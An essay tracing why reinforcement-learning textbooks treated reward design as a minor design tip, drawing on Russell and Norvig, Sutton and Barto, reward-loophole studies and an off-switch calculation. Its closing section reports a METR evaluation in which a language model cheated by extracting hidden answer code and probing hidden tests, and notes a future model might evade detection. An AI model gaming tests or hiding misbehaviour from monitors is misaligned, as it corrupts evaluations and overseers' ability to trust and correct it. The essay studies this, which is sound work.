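Russell and Norvig's 1995 edition closed with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that it raised possible good and bad outcomes but contained "no firm conclusions". By 2010, he writes, many people were worried about superhuman AI, but few of them were mainstream AI researchers. He was convinced by 2013 that the question belonged in the mainstream.

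Russell blames how researchers defined intelligence. They called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives, and then tried to make machines more intelligent. By this definition, if the objective is to collect dirt, a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and collects it again is more intelligent than one that cleans the floor and stops. The definition gives researchers no reason to ask whether the objective is good. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Russell on its podcast, describes the assumption that the objective is known as "so obvious it almost doesn't even seem like a design choice".

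Russell's history of the field suggests another reason, though he doesn't apply it to the textbook's advice. Researchers whose programs rarely achieved their objectives had little reason to worry about a program that was too good at achieving the wrong one. He writes that enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s because "the machines just weren't smart enough". His course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990, five years before the textbook appeared.

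Russell was treating faulty objectives as a technical problem well before he concluded that the whole approach was mistaken. He proposed inferring rewards from behaviour in 1998 and helped to prove the theorem on safe reward shaping in 1999.

### Small worlds and cheap repairs

The machine in Exercise 2.5 has five actions, none of which can make a mess. A computer could check all 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible sequences of ten actions. A designer who found a loophole in such a world could remove an action or change a line of code and run the program again.

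Sutton and Barto wrote in 2018 that most applications still learned from simulated experience, which protects the real world from an agent's mistakes. They thought warnings about the dangers of AI mattered most for agents that learn in the real world. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers and suggested that researchers had removed them through trial and error before publication. If so, loopholes may have been common in the laboratory even though few appeared in published papers.

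Some researchers didn't regard it as a fault when an agent exploited a loophole. DeepMind (2020), an AI company owned by Google, points out that someone developing a learning algorithm only wants to know whether it can achieve the objective it was given. From that point of view, exploiting a loophole is "a good sign".

In Booth and colleagues' study, more than half of the experts submitted a faulty reward even though the agent had only six actions and at most 36 squares. This suggests that loopholes were not easy to see even in small worlds. A better explanation for why nobody needed a theory of them is that small worlds made them easy to fix.

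A system with few available actions can still have wide effects. Russell's example is a social media algorithm that aims to maximise clicks and can only choose what to show users. He argues that it gets the most clicks by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can then more easily choose items they will click on. Russell also blames such algorithms for political upheavals, a much larger claim that is hard to test.

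### A theory that begins with the reward

The definition of a Markov decision process (MDP) includes the reward, so every theorem about finding the best policy assumes that somebody has already chosen the reward. Harvard's *Designing Reward Functions*, a set of undated course slides, makes this explicit: "When we studied MDPs, the reward function is pre-defined."

The theory made it possible to prove which policy was best for a given reward, but it offered no comparable way to determine which of two rewards was better. By 2021, Knox and colleagues had looked for research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects and found none. Textbook writers in the 1990s could hardly have given students more than a rule of thumb.

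The later work on rewards is a partial counterexample, because safe shaping, inverse reinforcement learning and the search for the best reward each gave mathematical form to some part of the problem. But each still has to start from an original reward, an expert's behaviour or a fitness function. Sutton and Barto's 2018 description of an automated search for rewards includes a "high-level" objective meant to encode the designer's true goal, and somebody has to write that objective too. This explanation has the most direct support of those considered here, because Russell and Norvig later named the assumption of a given objective as a flaw.

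### Games with a built-in score

In the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto say that designing a reward can be easy when the goal is a high score in a well-defined game. Five of that edition's eight case studies come from games: backgammon, checkers, the wagers in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Atari video games and Go. The other three cover computer memory control, personalised web pages and the flight of gliders. Russell and Norvig make a similar point in 2020 about chess and finding the shortest path, where "the task comes with an objective built in".

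This explains why stating the goal seemed to need little discussion. It doesn't explain why the warning against subgoal rewards was neglected, since Sutton and Barto illustrated it with a game. And participants in Booth and colleagues' study added their own rewards even though the score was undisputed.

A built-in score is also less safe than it looks. Russell and Norvig's 2020 edition discusses what a capable machine might do to win, and calls this behaviour "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective" (quoted in a LessWrong discussion). Sutton and Barto's advice to reward a chess program only for winning is sound as long as the program can do nothing except make legal moves.

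### Little space and few exercises

In the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, Section 3.2, "Goals and Rewards", takes up little more than a page, and a new section on designing reward signals adds about three. Together they make up less than 1% of the 480 pages before the references, while the chapter on choosing between slot machines takes up 22 pages. Knox and colleagues count "merely 4 paragraphs" on designing a reward without a known performance metric, which seems harsh, since they cite only the first page of the newer section.

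Students also got little practice in finding loopholes. The maze exercise concerns a reward from which the robot learns nothing, and the vacuum exercise leaves out the action that would create a loophole, so students could solve both without finding a way to cheat.

Sutton and Barto appear to break their own rule in one place, as Booth and colleagues point out in a footnote. The Dyna-Q+ agent gets a bonus of κ√τ, where κ is a small constant, for trying an action it has not tried for τ steps. With κ = 0.01, the bonus after 10,000 steps is 1, as much as many maze robots get for reaching the exit. The bonus is meant to make the agent explore, so one could count it as part of the learning method rather than the goal. But a student who sees it learns that adding to the reward is a normal way to improve an agent.

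Textbooks may have given reward design little space because there was little theory about how to choose a reward, in which case the lack of space doesn't explain why the advice stayed a design tip. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study had at least passed a course covering reinforcement learning or used it in research, but they still broke the rule. The study doesn't record how much their courses covered rewards, so it can't show whether a longer treatment would have helped.

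### Imagined cases

The dirt-dumping cleaner and the piece-taking chess program were both hypothetical examples, so a reader in the 1990s could see each as a joke or as a mistake that no competent designer would make.

Sutton and Barto wrote in 2018 that most people who have worked with reinforcement learning have probably seen a system earn a high reward in an unexpected way. Practitioners evidently had plenty of real cases, but even then the book illustrated the problem with stories. It used Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom floods the house, and "The Monkey's Paw", a tale of wishes granted too literally, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had used as a warning in 1964. The cover of that edition shows the paths of Randløv's simulated bicycle, but neither the section on designing rewards nor the closing remarks mentions that an earlier version of the bicycle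 had learned to ride in circles.

The bicycle case is also the best evidence that reporting a failure could make a difference. Randløv and Alstrøm published it in 1998, and a year later Ng, Harada and Russell published a general remedy for that kind of loophole. But reports of robots that exploited their rewards did not lead to a comparable theory of how to choose the original reward. Real cases seem to have helped most where the problem could be fixed mathematically, though a single success is weak evidence for that.

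### What the 2018 and 2020 editions added

Sutton and Barto open their new section by saying that the success of an application "strongly depends" on the reward. They acknowledge that designers usually find one by informal trial and error, and they warn that agents can discover undesirable or even dangerous ways to get reward. They also recommend shaping, a technique from animal training in which the designer starts with an easily earned reward and changes it step by step into the one for the real task.

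In their closing remarks, Sutton and Barto say that a designer who specifies behaviour only through a reward can't tell how well the agent will do what was wanted until it has finished learning. They list ways to reduce the risk, such as hard limits on behaviour and the use of several objectives at once, and call for methods from control engineering to keep agents safe while they are still learning. They regard the hazards as similar to ones engineers have managed before. This discussion is in the seventeenth and last chapter, but the preface recommends the first ten chapters for a one-semester course, so many students will still read only the short section from the first edition.

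Russell and Norvig changed the opening chapter of their book. In the 2020 edition, they describe the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fully specified objective, and say it is "probably not the right model in the long run". The chapter also has a section on the risks and benefits of AI. In a later essay, Russell predicts that the standard model will become "progressively untenable" outside the laboratory because nobody can specify objectives completely and correctly.

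A later chapter of the book gives a mathematical example of the alternative. A robot called Robbie is considering whether to book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman called Harriet, but he doesn't know how much the booking is worth to her. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the room is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Booking at once is worth 6 − 2 = 4 on average. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will refuse whenever the value is negative, so the −5 becomes 0 and asking is worth 6 on average. If Robbie were certain that she wanted the room, asking would gain him nothing.

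The book's first chapter generalizes this to the claim that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about their objective. Commenters on LessWrong objected that a designer could also create this incentive by rewarding the machine for being switched off. The result holds for the hotel example, where asking carries no penalty and Harriet always knows what she wants. If interrupting her carried a 3-point penalty, asking would be worth only 3 points, and Robbie would book the room.

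The same calculation for the vacuum cleaner shows how weak the incentive to ask can be. If the machine gives equal weight to the two readings of its score, dirt collected and fewer dirty squares, its expected score from dumping and sucking up dirt is 250 points. If it asks first, it can choose the right behaviour for either reading and score 500 or 2, an average of 251. Asking raises the expected score by only one point, so the machine would dump dirt without asking if the question took more than one point off its score.

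### Teaching and practice in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 edition still teaches the two vacuum measures, as the reader's notes in *Russell Norvig Chapter 02* show. Some courses now go further. In the Harvard slides, students design a reward for a ride-sharing service, where nobody supplies the score. Knox's lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, treats shaping, trial and error, and discounting as separate ways a reward can go wrong.

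Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's own reward system might inform AI safety, thinks this is far too little. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a post online by December 2025, he argues that a typical 300-page textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. The page counts for Sutton and Barto's second edition roughly match his description. He points out that the reward is a tiny part of the code but has a large effect. If a programmer swaps +1 and −1 in a program that learns to win a board game, it will learn to lose just as skilfully.

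Byrnes also argues that a penalty for bad behaviour is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward can respond only to what somebody or something detects. An owner who deducts points whenever she sees the vacuum cleaner dump dirt gives it a reason to dump dirt while she is out. He proposes starting with the question of how the human brain's reward system produces compassion, at least in some people some of the time. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as proof that a suitable reward exists. Byrnes admits that nobody knows the right reward for a powerful AI system and that there may not be one.

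He is concerned with future agents built around reinforcement learning, but systems based on language models already exploit the way people score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

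The result depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

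In Russell and Norvig's terms, METR's tests are a performance measure. Passing them stands in for doing the task properly, just as the weight of the dirt a vacuum agent collects stands in for a clean floor, and both are easier to check than the real goal. But a program that can write and run its own code can do far more than the vacuum agent. Nobody can list everything it might try, so a designer can't find the loopholes by going through its actions in advance.

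METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught cases of it. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection.
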